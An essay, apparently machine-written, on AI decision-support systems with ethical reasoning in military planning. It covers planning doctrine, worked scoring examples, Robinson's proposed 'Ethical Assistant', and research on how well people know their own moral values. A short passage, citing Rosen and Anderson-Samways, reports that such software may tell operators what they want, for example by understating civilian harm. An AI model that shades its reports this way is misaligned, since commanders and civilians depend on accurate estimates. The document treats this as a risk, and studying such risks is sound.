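# AI decision aids with ethical reasoning in military planning, and the limits set by commanders' self-knowledge and bias

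## Military planning, AI decision support and the values a plan contains

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that analyses information or recommends options while a human makes the decision. Armed forces use such software mainly to process intelligence and to find and rank targets, and some are starting to try it for planning whole operations. Several military writers and research programmes propose an ethical decision aid, an AI-DSS that also assesses options against a set of moral values. One example is Aaron Robinson's "Ethical Assistant", proposed in a US Naval War College paper.

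An ethical decision aid needs an account of what the commander or the state values and a view of how adversaries, partners and civilians will respond to a plan. Ordinary planning software can largely do without these inputs, and people may be poor at supplying either. How much that matters depends on how military plans are made and where in that process someone has to weigh one outcome against another.

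### From a commander's intent to a chosen plan

In large forces, a staff of specialists writes the commander's plans, following a fixed sequence that varies little between Western armies. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) sets out the alliance's version. A higher headquarters sends a directive, and the staff works out what the mission requires, what limits apply and what it will have to assume. The commander then issues an initial intent, a short written description of what the force must accomplish and under what conditions, including which risks the commander will and will not accept.

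The staff uses the intent to develop several courses of action, the alternative plans from which the commander will choose. It first considers the adversary's options, especially the most likely and the most dangerous, and what other parties in the area, including civilians, will do. It then drafts its own courses of action and tests each one against five criteria. Each must be feasible with the time, space and resources available, complete, suited to the mission, and different enough from the others to offer a real choice. It must also be acceptable, meaning that its likely gains justify its likely losses.

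Planners then test the surviving drafts in a wargame. In the US Army's version, described in the planning manual *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), the staff gathers round a map and talks through each stage of the operation as an action, a reaction and a counteraction. The intelligence officer plays the enemy commander and tries to win. After each turn, the leader of the game rules on what happened, usually with a calculator that estimates relative combat power and casualties. No such calculator covers the effect on the population, and under the manual the leader rules on that using only judgement and experience.

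Finally, the staff compares the courses of action against criteria the commander has approved and recommends one. The commander may accept it, change it, merge it with another or have the staff start again. Under NATO doctrine, the commander should explain the choice and its risks.

The arithmetic in this comparison contains a lot of moral judgement that is easy to miss. *ATP 5-0.2-1* warns that one common scoring method can make a gallon of fuel count as much as a casualty. The manual also describes a more refined method, "relative value". It gives the worst plan on each criterion 0 points, the best 100 and any others a score in proportion, then adds up the points. In an example with invented figures, a brigade must seize a river crossing beside a town. It can shell the defenders and then attack, or send infantry to clear the streets on foot.

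| | Shelling first | Infantry on foot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected casualties among own troops | 10 | 40 |
| Expected civilian casualties | 50 | 5 |
| Points for sparing own troops | 100 | 0 |
| Points for sparing civilians | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The two plans tie. In effect, the staff has treated 30 casualties among its own troops as equal to 45 among civilians, although nobody decided that they were. If the civilian figure for the shelling plan rose from 50 to 500, the plans would still tie, because the worse plan on each criterion scores 0 however bad it is. The commander can break the tie by weighting the criteria. If civilian harm has a weight of *w* and own casualties a weight of 1 − *w*, the infantry plan wins whenever *w* is greater than one half. The choice then depends entirely on *w*, which expresses the commander's values, and the size of the expected harm has no effect.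 With a third plan, the scores would reflect some of that information, but they would still depend on which plans were compared. In the manual, such a matrix is a starting point for discussion between commander and staff, which is sensible because the totals alone cannot settle much.

### Approving a target and planning an operation

Public debate about military AI has concentrated on targeting, where the decision is narrower than in planning. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example in which an AI system combines intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of harm to nearby civilians. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use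 only the aircraft and weapons already on station. The only munition available has a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer must weigh the chance that the target escapes against a higher risk to civilians.

Deciding whether to strike a target is hard, but most of the terms are fixed, including the target's location and the weapon's known effect. Before that decision arises, a plan has already settled what the force is trying to achieve, which kinds of target deserve priority, how fast to move, and who bears the danger. The plan may commit thousands of people for months. Its results also depend on what other parties do in return, so NATO tells planners to assess how each actor is likely to respond to military action, including whether it will respond with violence. A lawyer can compare one strike with an estimate of the damage, but an operation that provokes a neighbouring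 state or drives a partner out of a coalition is much harder to judge in advance.

### Where moral choices enter

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in war, sets the outer limits of a military plan. The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require commanders and planners to take all feasible steps to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm.

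These rules exclude some plans but permit many others. "Excessive" and "feasible" have no numerical definition, and two lawful plans can differ a good deal in whom they put at risk. In the river-crossing example, both plans might pass legal review. Choosing between them requires deciding how much danger soldiers should accept to spare civilians, and decent commanders disagree about this.

This question appears most openly in doctrine's acceptability test. NATO asks staffs to weigh a plan's likely achievements against the forces it commits, the casualties it will cause, its collateral effects, its impact on society and the probable media reaction, but does not specify how to trade one against another. Commanders also have a duty to consider how to limit casualties, and the doctrine gives a political reason for estimating friendly losses as well: the estimate indicates how far the public will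 support the operation. A staff could therefore favour the plan that protects its own soldiers out of concern for them or because it expects voters at home to tire of the war, and the written plan would look the same in either case.

Rules of engagement, the directives that define when and how forces may use force, turn such judgements into instructions. A rule that forbids firing on a building until someone confirms that it holds no civilians moves some risk from the residents to the soldiers outside. In a coalition the rules may differ between contingents, because each state has its own legal obligations and may attach national caveats, which restrict what its troops may do. If one ally will not let its forces take part in shelling a town, another ally's troops may have to do it, or the commander may have to drop the plan. A fast advance that suits the leading army may also leave a weaker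 partner holding an exposed flank, and that partner's government will notice the added risk to its troops.

### What AI decision support does now

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, is the fullest recent account of these systems. It describes six functions. An AI-DSS takes in many kinds of data, from sensor reports and imagery to logistics records, and organises them into a knowledge base that it keeps up to date. It generates information suited to each user's job, and lets users build their own displays and reports. Once a human has decided, it automates steps such as drafting and sending orders. It shares information with other authorised users, and it exchanges data directly with existing military systems, so nobody has to retype it.

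In intelligence work, AI decision aids bring scattered reports together and point out unusual patterns. In targeting, they produce ranked lists and suggest which unit should fire, the use for which the US military's Maven Smart System is best known. Planning is the least developed of the three uses, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco make two proposals for planning systems that do not yet exist.

The first would keep artillery units supplied with ammunition. Staffs now compile stock reports by hand, and these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. An AI-DSS could connect stocks to planned fire missions, maintain a draft order for the commander to review, and plan delivery routes.

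The second proposal concerns the cycle by which a headquarters plans a day of air operations, which takes 72 hours from guidance to the first sortie. Planners spend about the first 12 hours on objectives and guidance. They then develop and rank targets, choose weapons, allocate aircraft and crews, and write the orders. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect the largest gains in managing the target list, allocating aircraft and producing the orders. Allocation takes 12 to 18 hours and resembles the scheduling problem that parcel companies solve every day. They think software could cut it to perhaps a few hours. They doubt that AI tools could reliably match weapons to targets or plan the tactics of each mission, and leave that to experienced people. For both proposals, they see access to data as a bigger obstacle than writing the software, because individual units keep much of the data in their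 own spreadsheets and slides.

Such tools can have moral effects without any moral reasoning. Planners who work from an out-of-date target list may strike a site that someone has since moved to the no-strike list, and a single shared list makes that mistake less likely. But the scheduling software needs the targets and their priorities as inputs. Commanders settle those priorities in the opening stage of the air cycle, which *Beyond Targeting* sets aside as mainly a matter of strategic planning.

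Other experiments come closer to that stage. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes one at the US Army Command and General Staff College, where a conventional staff of 14 students did mission analysis alongside a team of two students with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes another trial there, in which staff used large language models to help wargame courses of action. But Wilcox and Metcalf (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) question whether language models in their current role suit planning at the operational and strategic levels, and whether a staff of agents built only on such models is acceptable for the parts of war that are more art than science. Weighing lives against objectives is surely one of those parts.

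### What an ethical decision aid would add

An ordinary AI-DSS might estimate that shelling the town will cause 50 civilian casualties. An ethical decision aid would also report that this plan conflicts with the priority the commander has given to civilians, or that the recommended option shifts danger onto a partner's troops. Planners would use the aid in the acceptability test and when choosing and weighting criteria, and they would use its forecasts of other parties' behaviour in the wargame.

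Klaus, in *Transcending weapon systems*, objects to part of this in principle. Soldiers expect to risk their lives under human commanders who weigh the consequences, and Klaus argues that automated calculation of losses may reduce people to data points and hide the moral significance of the choice. The objection has force, though staffs already estimate casualties and add up scores. An aid that showed how a scoring table weighs casualties against other factors would make the moral choice easier to see, but one that returned only a verdict would have the effect Klaus fears.

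The aid's advice then depends heavily on which values it applies. Stated values are the moral priorities that a person or institution professes, as when the brigade commander writes in the planning guidance that the safety of the townspeople comes before speed. Revealed values are the priorities implied by their choices. If the same commander picks the shelling plan in exercise after exercise, the choices imply that sparing soldiers, or saving time, matters more than the guidance suggests. Either record may be a poor guide to the commander's actual values, because the written guidance may be what the commander thinks a superior wants to read, and the choices may reflect orders or a shortage of infantry.

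Value alignment means making a system's choices match a chosen set of human values. Engineers might adjust an aid until it ranks plans for the crossing as this commander would. They can do this by measuring decision-maker attributes, which are tendencies in how someone decides, such as favouring members of their own unit. But the aid could then match the commander by reproducing a tendency that the commander would, on reflection, disown.

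The commander must also trust the aid's advice as much as its reliability warrants. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than that, as when a staff officer accepts a low estimate of civilian casualties although a patrol reported that morning that the school was full of displaced families. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, as when an officer dismisses a sound warning about the school because the system once misplaced a bridge, even though the system's record is better than the staff's own.

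Klaus points out that people are less likely to question suggestions that match their preferences. This is a problem for an ethical decision aid, because a commander will usually like advice fitted to their own values. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that the software may produce the output its operators want, for example by understating civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Over time, relying on such advice could also cause moral deskilling, the loss of the ability to make moral judgements through lack of practice.

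Planners can also misjudge other people through mirror-imaging, the assumption that another party shares their reasoning and values. The brigade's staff might expect the defenders to abandon the crossing once surrounded, because the staff would do so, when the defenders regard retreat as a disgrace and mean to fight from house to house. If the aid uses that assumption, it will greatly underestimate civilian casualties and recommend the wrong plan, even with a perfect statement of the commander's values. An aid might instead catch such mistakes by comparing a commander's choices with their stated priorities or by proposing a reaction that nobody on the staff had considered. Can an aid improve a plan when its user misdescribes their own values or misreads the other parties?

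## The proposal for an Ethical Assistant and the arguments about it

Commander Aaron Robinson of the US Navy argues in *An Ethically Assisted Future* that it can, because building and using the aid would teach people what they value. Robinson wrote the paper for a graduate certificate in ethics and emerging military technologies at the US Naval War College. The paper is undated, but it cites a Pentagon memorandum of 26 May 2021 and several articles from that spring, so it was probably written in mid-2021. It therefore predates the chatbots that army staffs now use in planning trials, and it leaves most of the engineering unspecified.

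The paper starts from the idea that strategy exists to protect a society's values as well as its territory, and that a state that abandons its values to win a war changes itself more than defeat would have. Robinson adds the practical point that the United States draws much of its strength from allies who share its values, so betraying those values harms it more than similar conduct would harm China or Russia.

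An invented scenario illustrates the danger. On the night of 30 June 2031, a destroyer, the USS Pride of America, is sailing through waters claimed by both Vietnam and China. About 60 fishing boats approach and switch on bright lights, dazzling the bridge crew. Minutes later the ship loses the data feed from its drones. The captain takes the lights and the lost feed for a coordinated attack and activates the automated defences, which sink 37 boats and kill 753 people within 15 minutes. Fishermen commonly use such lights at night, and a faulty encryption update had cut off the drones. Countries across the region expel American diplomats, and China gains almost complete control of the South China Sea.

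No planning aid could have advised the captain in those few minutes. Robinson argues that staffs should work out the consequences of automated defences and pre-planned responses before they send the ship. But the disaster also resulted from the crew misreading other people, because they could not believe that the boats were there without the Chinese military's knowledge. An aid that used the same assumption might well have approved the ship's orders.

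### How the Ethical Assistant would work

The strategist first enters their values, including a ranking of what matters and limits on what they will accept, such as a level of civilian harm from air strikes or a risk of famine in a third country. Two strategists from the same state may enter different values. In Robinson's example, one sees the United States mainly as an anti-imperial power that defends self-government, and wants to avoid any objective that moves towards occupation. Another sees it as the champion of individual opportunity in a free market, and would get a different assessment of the same plan.

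The software has two parts that run in parallel. One predicts a range of outcomes for a strategy and how likely they are. The other checks those outcomes against the strategist's objectives and values and flags any conflicts. If a staff wants to disconnect a power station from an adversary's grid, for example, the first part has to estimate the deaths from each way of doing it, the short-term and long-term effects of the lost power, and what residents would do to cope. The second part needs these estimates to assess whether the strike fits the values behind the strategy.

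Outcomes depend on how people act, so the assistant also needs models of adversaries, allies and neutral parties, each with its own values. For mainland Southeast Asia, Robinson imagines separate models for Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia, Thailand and Myanmar, which would also distinguish each government from its public. There are too many possible sequences of action and reaction to map, so one suggested method is Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to explore the more promising branches by sampling. In Go, however, the rules are fixed and both players want to win, while in a war the designers must guess what the other side wants. The paper warns them not to project American values onto other actors, but gives them no reliable way to find out whether they have done so.

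Part of the remedy is to build several assistants. Two departments that share an ethical framework but have different priorities could use one design with different weights. If one department reasons from total welfare and another from duties of care, they would probably need separate designs. Robinson wants two or three distinct designs in an organisation as large as the Department of Defense, so that disagreements between them can expose a bias that one team built in without noticing. Too many designs would slow planning. This safeguard catches only errors that the designs do not share. If two assistants rely on the same mistaken intelligence estimate of an adversary's resolve, comparing them will not reveal the mistake.

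After the decision, the assistant keeps monitoring the data and warns when results drift from the original aims and values. The paper's clearest example is a civilian one, the North American Free Trade Agreement. When the United States joined, its leaders promised job training and new industries for the regions that would lose work, but in Robinson's account they largely failed to follow through. A running scorecard might have reminded them of the promise. Military plans contain similar promises, such as restoring a town's water supply once the fighting has moved on.

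The assistant measures drift against the values the strategist held at the start. Robinson expects war to change people's values, because heavy losses feed a demand for revenge and success encourages larger aims.

### The 2003 invasion of Iraq

Robinson considers what an American assistant would have contributed before the invasion of Iraq. The US government argued that Iraq's concealment of its weapons programmes violated the principles of the international community, and that al-Qaeda might use the weapons against Western targets. An assistant that gave weight to international law would have compared the situation with earlier ones and found an inconsistency, because neither the United States nor the United Nations had intervened over earlier uses of chemical weapons, such as those in the Iran–Iraq war.

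From this, the paper infers that the assistant would have identified two values behind the policy: the safety of the United States and its allies from an al-Qaeda attack with Iraqi weapons, and the normal running of the Western-dominated economic order, including control of Middle Eastern oil. In Robinson's view, this finding would not have weakened the American case for war. It would have forced the president to clarify his message, since he was also promoting democracy and human rights, and allowed an open debate about aims that authors later treated as a scandal.

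The assistant would also have examined the occupation, using data from the 1991 Gulf War, the Iran–Iraq War, and the history of revolutions and imposed governments. It would have marked two periods as critical, the weeks after the regime collapsed and the handover from military to civilian control. It could have warned against barring all members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party from government, because such a ban presumed guilt and gave people who had lost their livelihoods a reason to support their families by other means. Later it would have shown that tactically successful raids and the treatment of women and families were producing new recruits for the insurgents.

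Finally, it would have forecast other parties' responses. Robinson mentions Russia's conduct in the Security Council, the effect of the Democratic Party's decisions on support at home, and the reactions of Israel, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Iran. Designers cannot model everyone, and Robinson asks whether they would have thought to include the Iraqi Kurds. Other governments might have run their own assistants. A forecast of the casualties and the economic and environmental damage could then have started a debate about whether the hoped-for peace justified this harm, although Robinson accepts that it might not have changed which countries supported the war.

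The Iraq case is weak evidence that an assistant would help. Nobody built or ran one, and its imagined warnings closely match what critics of the war had concluded by 2021. Robinson admits that the critical periods are apparent in hindsight. A fair test would give an assistant only the information planners had in early 2003, and would count its false alarms as well as its successes. Some of that information was wrong. Investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons after the invasion, so an assistant that relied on the prewar intelligence would probably have exaggerated the danger of leaving Iraq alone.

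The inference about motives is weak too. The uneven response to chemical weapons shows that American policy followed no consistent rule against them, but it does not show that oil was the reason. The September 2001 attacks had changed how much risk the government would tolerate, which could explain the same pattern.

Many prominent people gave similar warnings at the time. Robinson thinks that officials often dismissed these warnings as party politics, and that an assistant could avoid this because it has no agenda beyond supporting the strategist. That seems optimistic, because an administration that had chosen the assistant's values could hardly present it to opponents as neutral, and officials who disliked its output could dismiss it as biased just as easily.

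### How accurate the inputs have to be

An invented example shows how much can depend on the commander's values and on the forecast. Suppose that an aid scores each plan as follows:

Score = 100 × chance of success − *a* × civilian deaths − *b* × own deaths

The weight *a* is how many percentage points of success the commander would give up to spare one civilian, and *b* is the same for one of their own soldiers.

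| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Expected civilian deaths | 40 | 10 |
| Expected own deaths | 5 | 20 |
| Score when *a* = 1.1 and *b* = 1 | 41 | 44 |
| Score when *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 1 | 49 | 46 |

The commander states an *a* of 1.1, so the aid recommends plan B by 44 to 41. But the commander's past choices imply an *a* of 0.9, which would favor plan A by 49 to 46. Few people could detect such a small difference in their own values, yet it determines whether the force adopts plan A, with 40 expected civilian deaths, or plan B, with 10.

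A misreading of the adversary can reverse the result just as easily. Planners might have given plan B a 75 per cent chance of success because they assumed that the defenders would withdraw once surrounded. If the defenders mean to stay and the real chance is below 72 per cent, plan B is no longer the better choice, even at the stated *a* of 1.1. The same is true if the 75 per cent estimate is right but house-to-house fighting kills 13 civilians instead of 10. A commander with stronger priorities has more room for error, because at an *a* of 1.5 plan B remains the better choice as long as its chance of success is above 60 per cent.

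These figures suggest a better way to use an ethical decision aid, even though they look discouraging for one. Subtracting one score from the other shows that plan B scores higher whenever *a* is greater than (1 + *b*)/2, which is 1 when *b* is 1. The aid could report this threshold instead of a winner. The commander would then have to decide only whether sparing one civilian is worth more than one percentage point of success, which is much easier than stating an exact weight. If the commander cannot decide, the two plans are probably close to equal by the commander's own values. At either weight in the table, the lower-scoring plan is just 3 points behind. That gap reflects the commander's values, and the townspeople would measure it differently.

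Learning the weights from past choices is harder than the example implies. A single choice of plan A shows only that *a* was below (1 + *b*)/2. A commander with an *a* of 1.1 and a *b* of 1.3 would also choose plan A, by 39.5 to 38. This commander values civilians exactly as stated but cares more about their own soldiers than they said. The aid could detect that the commander's choices don't match their stated values, but it would need many more choices to find out which value was misstated. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has funded work on measuring such tendencies in decision-makers.

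### Is the argument from self-knowledge circular?

Robinson calls self-knowledge the essential starting point for an Ethical Assistant and a more refined self-assessment its most significant benefit. Taken literally, this is circular, because the aid depends on the self-knowledge it is meant to improve. Commanders who do not know their own values cannot enter them correctly, and advice based on the wrong values will reflect that error.

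Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, discuss the same difficulty in a civilian design, calling it the "bootstrapping problem". They concede that their adviser does not fully solve it, because users would judge the advice by the same criteria that produced it. Their partial answer is reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting one's principles and one's judgements about particular cases until they fit together. For example, if a utilitarian adviser recommends that someone give half their income to charity and they find this excessive, they may settle on a third, which is still more than they gave before, or decide that they are not a utilitarian after all. Either way, they learn what their stated principle required.

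The circle can therefore become a workable process of correction if it includes something the user did not supply, such as an unforeseen consequence of a principle or a record of the user's behaviour. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) argue for using behavioural records in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*. People often do not know their values before they choose, and their choices then shape those values, so introspection alone is circular and outside evidence might help.

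But the cycle can also lead the commander to adjust the principle when their judgement is at fault. Suppose the commander sees the recommendation of plan B, feels that it must be mistaken, and lowers *a* from 1.1 to 0.9. They may have realised that 1.1 was too high. Or they may have wanted plan A from the start, because heavy losses among their own troops would end their career, and have adjusted the principle to permit it. The scores match the commander's judgement in both cases, so the arithmetic cannot distinguish them. Reflective equilibrium tests for consistency, so it would not detect a bias that the commander applies consistently. Laboratory studies of how well people know their own moral values bear on how common this would be.

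An aid could make such self-deception harder by recording the old weight, prompting for a reason for the change, and applying the new weight to earlier cases. A commander who lowers *a* for this town, but would not do so for a similar town in an allied country, would need to explain the difference. Exposing such inconsistencies is a realistic benefit. Robinson goes further and expects the process to reveal people's true hierarchy of values. This assumes a settled hierarchy exists, but Giubilini and colleagues doubt that it always makes sense to speak of true values that precede our decisions.

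### Strategists who enter false values

A strategist might know their own values and lie about them. Robinson thinks the design guards against this, because other officials can see the values the strategist entered, and they debate and approve the plan on that basis. The strategist then has to answer for the plan and, Robinson argues, is bound by the values they entered, even if they lied.

This argument has some force. Commanders who privately prefer plan A, but enter an *a* of 1.1 to appear humane, will receive a recommendation for plan B and must follow it or explain why they did not. But they can more easily get plan A recommended by raising *b* to 1.3, which looks like proper concern for the troops, or by leaving the weights alone and reducing the estimate of plan B's chance of success from 75 to 71 per cent. Their stated values would still look admirable, and few outsiders could challenge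 the estimate, especially if the intelligence behind it is secret. A false value also has no effect unless it changes a ranking. A commander who falsely declares an *a* of 5 gets the same advice here as an honest one with an *a* of 1.1.

The trade example in Robinson's own paper also counts against the claim. American leaders made their promise to displaced workers in public, but that did not make them keep it. Keeping score might have helped, but only if someone outside the leaders' control could see the score and penalize failure. Robinson does require that experts be able to audit the assistant's methods and data. For a military plan, the auditors would have to examine the forecasts as closely as the values, and they would need the authority to send the plan back.

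### Why legal limits cannot be weights

The scoring formula allows a large enough benefit to outweigh any kind of harm. Suppose the staff adds a plan C, in which the force shells a residential street containing no military objective in order to frighten the town into surrender. The staff expects a 98 per cent chance of success, 42 civilian deaths and no losses of its own. With an *a* of 1.1 and a *b* of 1, plan C scores 51.8 and beats both others, even though the principle of distinction forbids it whatever its score.

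Raising the weight does not solve the problem. At an *a* of 1.4, plan C drops below plan B, but a version of plan C that killed 20 civilians would score 70 and easily rank first. An infinite weight would exclude plan C, but also every lawful plan that carries any risk to civilians. Legality also depends on more than the number of deaths. Deliberately killing one civilian is unlawful, while an attack on a military objective may be lawful even if the attacker expects several civilians to die.

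Proportionality involves weighing, but it applies to each attack separately and does not use the commander's personal weights. A single score for a whole plan could hide one disproportionate attack among several that harm nobody. An ethical decision aid should therefore remove clearly unlawful plans before scoring any, and refer doubtful ones to a military lawyer. This screening is difficult under the rule on precautions, because whether plan A takes all feasible steps to spare civilians depends partly on whether the force could reasonably have carried out something like plan B.

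Giubilini and Savulescu propose something similar in their "moral filters", basic limits that a panel of moral experts would place on the criteria users can enter. A military equivalent might stop a commander from setting *a* to zero. But their own example is a filter that prevents the software from advising anyone to kill or steal. They accept that their adviser would be unreliable where killing is justified, and reply that such cases are very rare in everyday life. Because these cases are routine in military planning, the filter would have to separate lawful from unlawful killing, a task they leave to more sophisticated software. Robinson gives limited help here, because the strategist sets the boundaries on acceptable harm and the paper describes ethics as "an effects-based field", which suits scoring better than prohibitions.

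### Advisers that recommend and assistants that ask

The civilian designs differ from the Ethical Assistant in ways that matter for planning. Giubilini and Savulescu model their artificial moral adviser on philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imagined judge who knows every non-moral fact, can consider them all at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Their software would approximate this judge but apply the user's own values. If a user who cares about animals asked for a restaurant, it would check how the meat on each menu was farmed. If users could not state their principles, it would ask them about particular cases and infer rules from their answers. It could also include the values of others affected by the choice, such as a vegetarian partner. A coalition commander would need roughly this feature.

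In these everyday cases the adviser mostly has to gather facts, and the user doesn't usually face an opponent who adapts to their choices. In war, an adversary who learns that a commander will avoid shelling houses may move troops into them. The civilian proposals make it plausible that software could help people apply their values, but they offer little reason to think it could predict an opponent.

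Giubilini and colleagues criticise advisers of this kind for relying on values that users declare, which may be out of date or inauthentic. They propose a language model trained on a person's own writing and record of decisions. It might detect that a user who says she is devoted to her parents has been visiting them less since she changed jobs, and that her career now seems to matter more to her than it did a year ago. Nobody had tested such a system for moral guidance when they wrote. Inferring a commander's values would also be harder, because a commander's written record consists largely of orders and plans that superiors shaped.

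The two approaches respond differently when a commander's priorities change. Suppose an ambush kills 30 of the brigade's soldiers, and over the next month the commander's choices imply that *a* has fallen from 1.1 to 0.9. The Ethical Assistant would compare new plans with the original 1.1 and warn of a departure. A model that follows its user's evolving values would point out the shift, but would then tend to advise according to the new priorities. That may be right in ordinary life, since people can learn from experience, but the fixed baseline seems safer in war, as long as the commander can revise it openly and a superior reviews the revision.

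An assistant could also refrain from recommending anything. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara develops a "Socratic" design that grew out of earlier work with Jan Deckers. This conversational program continually questions users so that they learn to examine their moral beliefs for factual, conceptual, logical and ethical rigour. *AI Moral Enhancement* contrasts it with systems that teach users which actions fit a given set of values. The Socratic assistant also supplies evidence and assesses whether a judgement is ethically plausible, so it is less neutral than it first appears. Giubilini and colleagues object that its emphasis on logical argument may leave too little room for emotion.

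At the river crossing, a Socratic assistant might ask why the commander expects the defenders to withdraw, and what would make the commander's own troops stay if they were in the defenders' position. It might also ask whether plan A would still be acceptable if the townspeople were the commander's fellow citizens. These questions do not require a value for *a*, so the design avoids the problem of inaccurate self-description at the outset. However, questions alone cannot show that plan B fails below a 72 per cent chance of success. A planning staff would also want the calculation, preferably after the questions. Developers have started to build systems that could combine the two, and *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) describes one that uses several language models to support reflective equilibrium.

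### Moral deskilling

Even accurate advice might cause moral deskilling in the long run. The philosopher Shannon Vallor raised this concern about military automation in 2015, and named moral perception, judgement and self-control as the abilities at risk. *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education*, an article on the use of AI in officer training, applies the argument to software that keeps supplying good options and ready-made justifications, which gives learners less reason to work out their own.

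Ringquist and Thompson (2026) develop the objection for AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS) in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, an article in the *InterAgency Journal*. They rely on Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and decide well. People acquire it by practice, as they become just by doing just acts. An officer who regularly accepts a machine's recommendations is practising deference, even if every recommendation is correct. Ringquist and Thompson do not oppose AI, and they add that officers who habitually ignore a useful tool may lack prudence. They want staff officers to learn to plan both with and without AI, partly because commanders will sometimes lose access to it.

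The objection is plausible, but Ringquist and Thompson do not measure any loss of moral skill. Their case study of Israeli targeting in Gaza concerns how fast AI-DSS produced recommendations, and they expressly leave aside whether the leaders involved lost such skill. If the effect is real, it would be particularly damaging to an Ethical Assistant, because the cycle of correction depends on users who can sense when something is wrong with a recommendation. Commanders who have stopped weighing lives for themselves would have no independent judgement to check the score against.

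*Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* also summarises a reply to this line of argument by Sigurd Hovd, who blames institutions more than individual loss of skill. Organisations decide what counts as success, who carries responsibility and how to measure virtue. If they reward officers for producing tidy ethical justifications, officers will learn to produce them with or without AI, so removing the software would not restore their judgement.

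A simulation called Major Plato gives a little evidence on whether an aid can give users practice in judgement instead of replacing their judgement. Officer cadets at Hungary's Ludovika University of Public Service used it for a semester in a military ethics course. A language model presents a difficult command situation, responds to each decision with consequences or counterarguments, and plays subordinate staff who sometimes help and sometimes only appear to. There is no single correct solution, but according to *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education*, many cadets looked for the answers that the system seemed to reward. They used stock phrases about proportionality and necessity that did not fit the situation, and some preferred to send machines even when this increased the risk to civilians. Others gave more thorough reasons as the course went on, and several referred to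 the simulation when explaining decisions in later field exercises. The findings show that both outcomes can occur, but not which is more likely, because the course had no control group and the findings rest partly on instructors' impressions.

The article's recommendations are still sensible. Instructors should have the cadets form a first judgement before they use the software, and grade their reasons in the discussion afterwards. The interface should ask users to name who would be harmed, and should show alternatives and uncertainty. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) reach a related conclusion in *Rage against the authority machines*. They think artificial moral advisers in general should inspire people to act morally instead of merely telling them how.

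A planning aid could follow the same approach by asking the commander to choose between plans A and B, and to record the reasons, before it displays any scores. The commander would get some practice, and the aid would have a record of the commander's values that its own advice had not influenced. This would take time, which is a drawback for a tool that Robinson justifies partly by the speed of modern war. Robinson also proposes using Ethical Assistants before a mission, to train commanders and their subordinates on the dilemmas they are likely to meet. Training seems the better place to start, because a staff would have an hour to argue about whether *a* is above or below 1.

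## Experiments on how well people know their own moral values

Commanders who argue about whether *a* is above or below 1 can go wrong in three ways. They may have a settled view but describe it badly. They may have no settled view, so that their answer depends on which plan the staff briefed first. Or they may describe their view correctly and then choose a plan that conflicts with it. The three failures need different remedies, but each would give an ethical decision aid much the same data, a stated value that does not match a choice. Psychologists have studied all three, mostly using civilians and invented dilemmas.

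### Defending answers that people never gave

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a conjuring trick to test whether people recognise their own moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The others rated current controversies, such as whether Israel's violence against Hamas was defensible despite the Palestinian civilian casualties.

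Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and came off the page, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had strongly agreed that harming the innocent can be permissible now appeared to have strongly agreed that it cannot. The experimenter then asked participants to read out three of their answers, two of them reversed, and explain each one.

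Participants caught just under half of the reversals, even counting suspicions they mentioned only afterwards, and 69 per cent missed at least one. Three raters who did not know the participants' original views judged that in 53 per cent of cases the participant argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Participants missed nearly a third of the reversals even when their original rating was a 1 or a 9, the strongest possible, and those who said they had strong moral opinions did no better than the rest. Politically active participants caught more reversals on current controversies than on general principles, which suggests that having argued about a specific question helps.

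Participants could reasonably trust a form they had just filled in, and some may have seen merit in both sides. Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that half of Swedes have no real attitudes on the most visible moral issues. The safer conclusion is that a fluent defence of a position is poor evidence that the speaker held it a few minutes earlier. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that other researchers have replicated this "choice blindness" in various domains, though that is not the same as repeating the moral survey.

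An aid that stores a commander's values could produce the same effect by accident. If a clerk entered a weight wrongly, or a new commander inherited a predecessor's profile, the commander might read the profile and defend it with conviction. Asking the commander for reasons would not catch the error. A better check would be to have commanders enter their values again without seeing the earlier entry, and compare the two.

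### Order and wording

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which professional philosophers read a set of cases changed their judgements about as much as it changed other people's. Their larger test, in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

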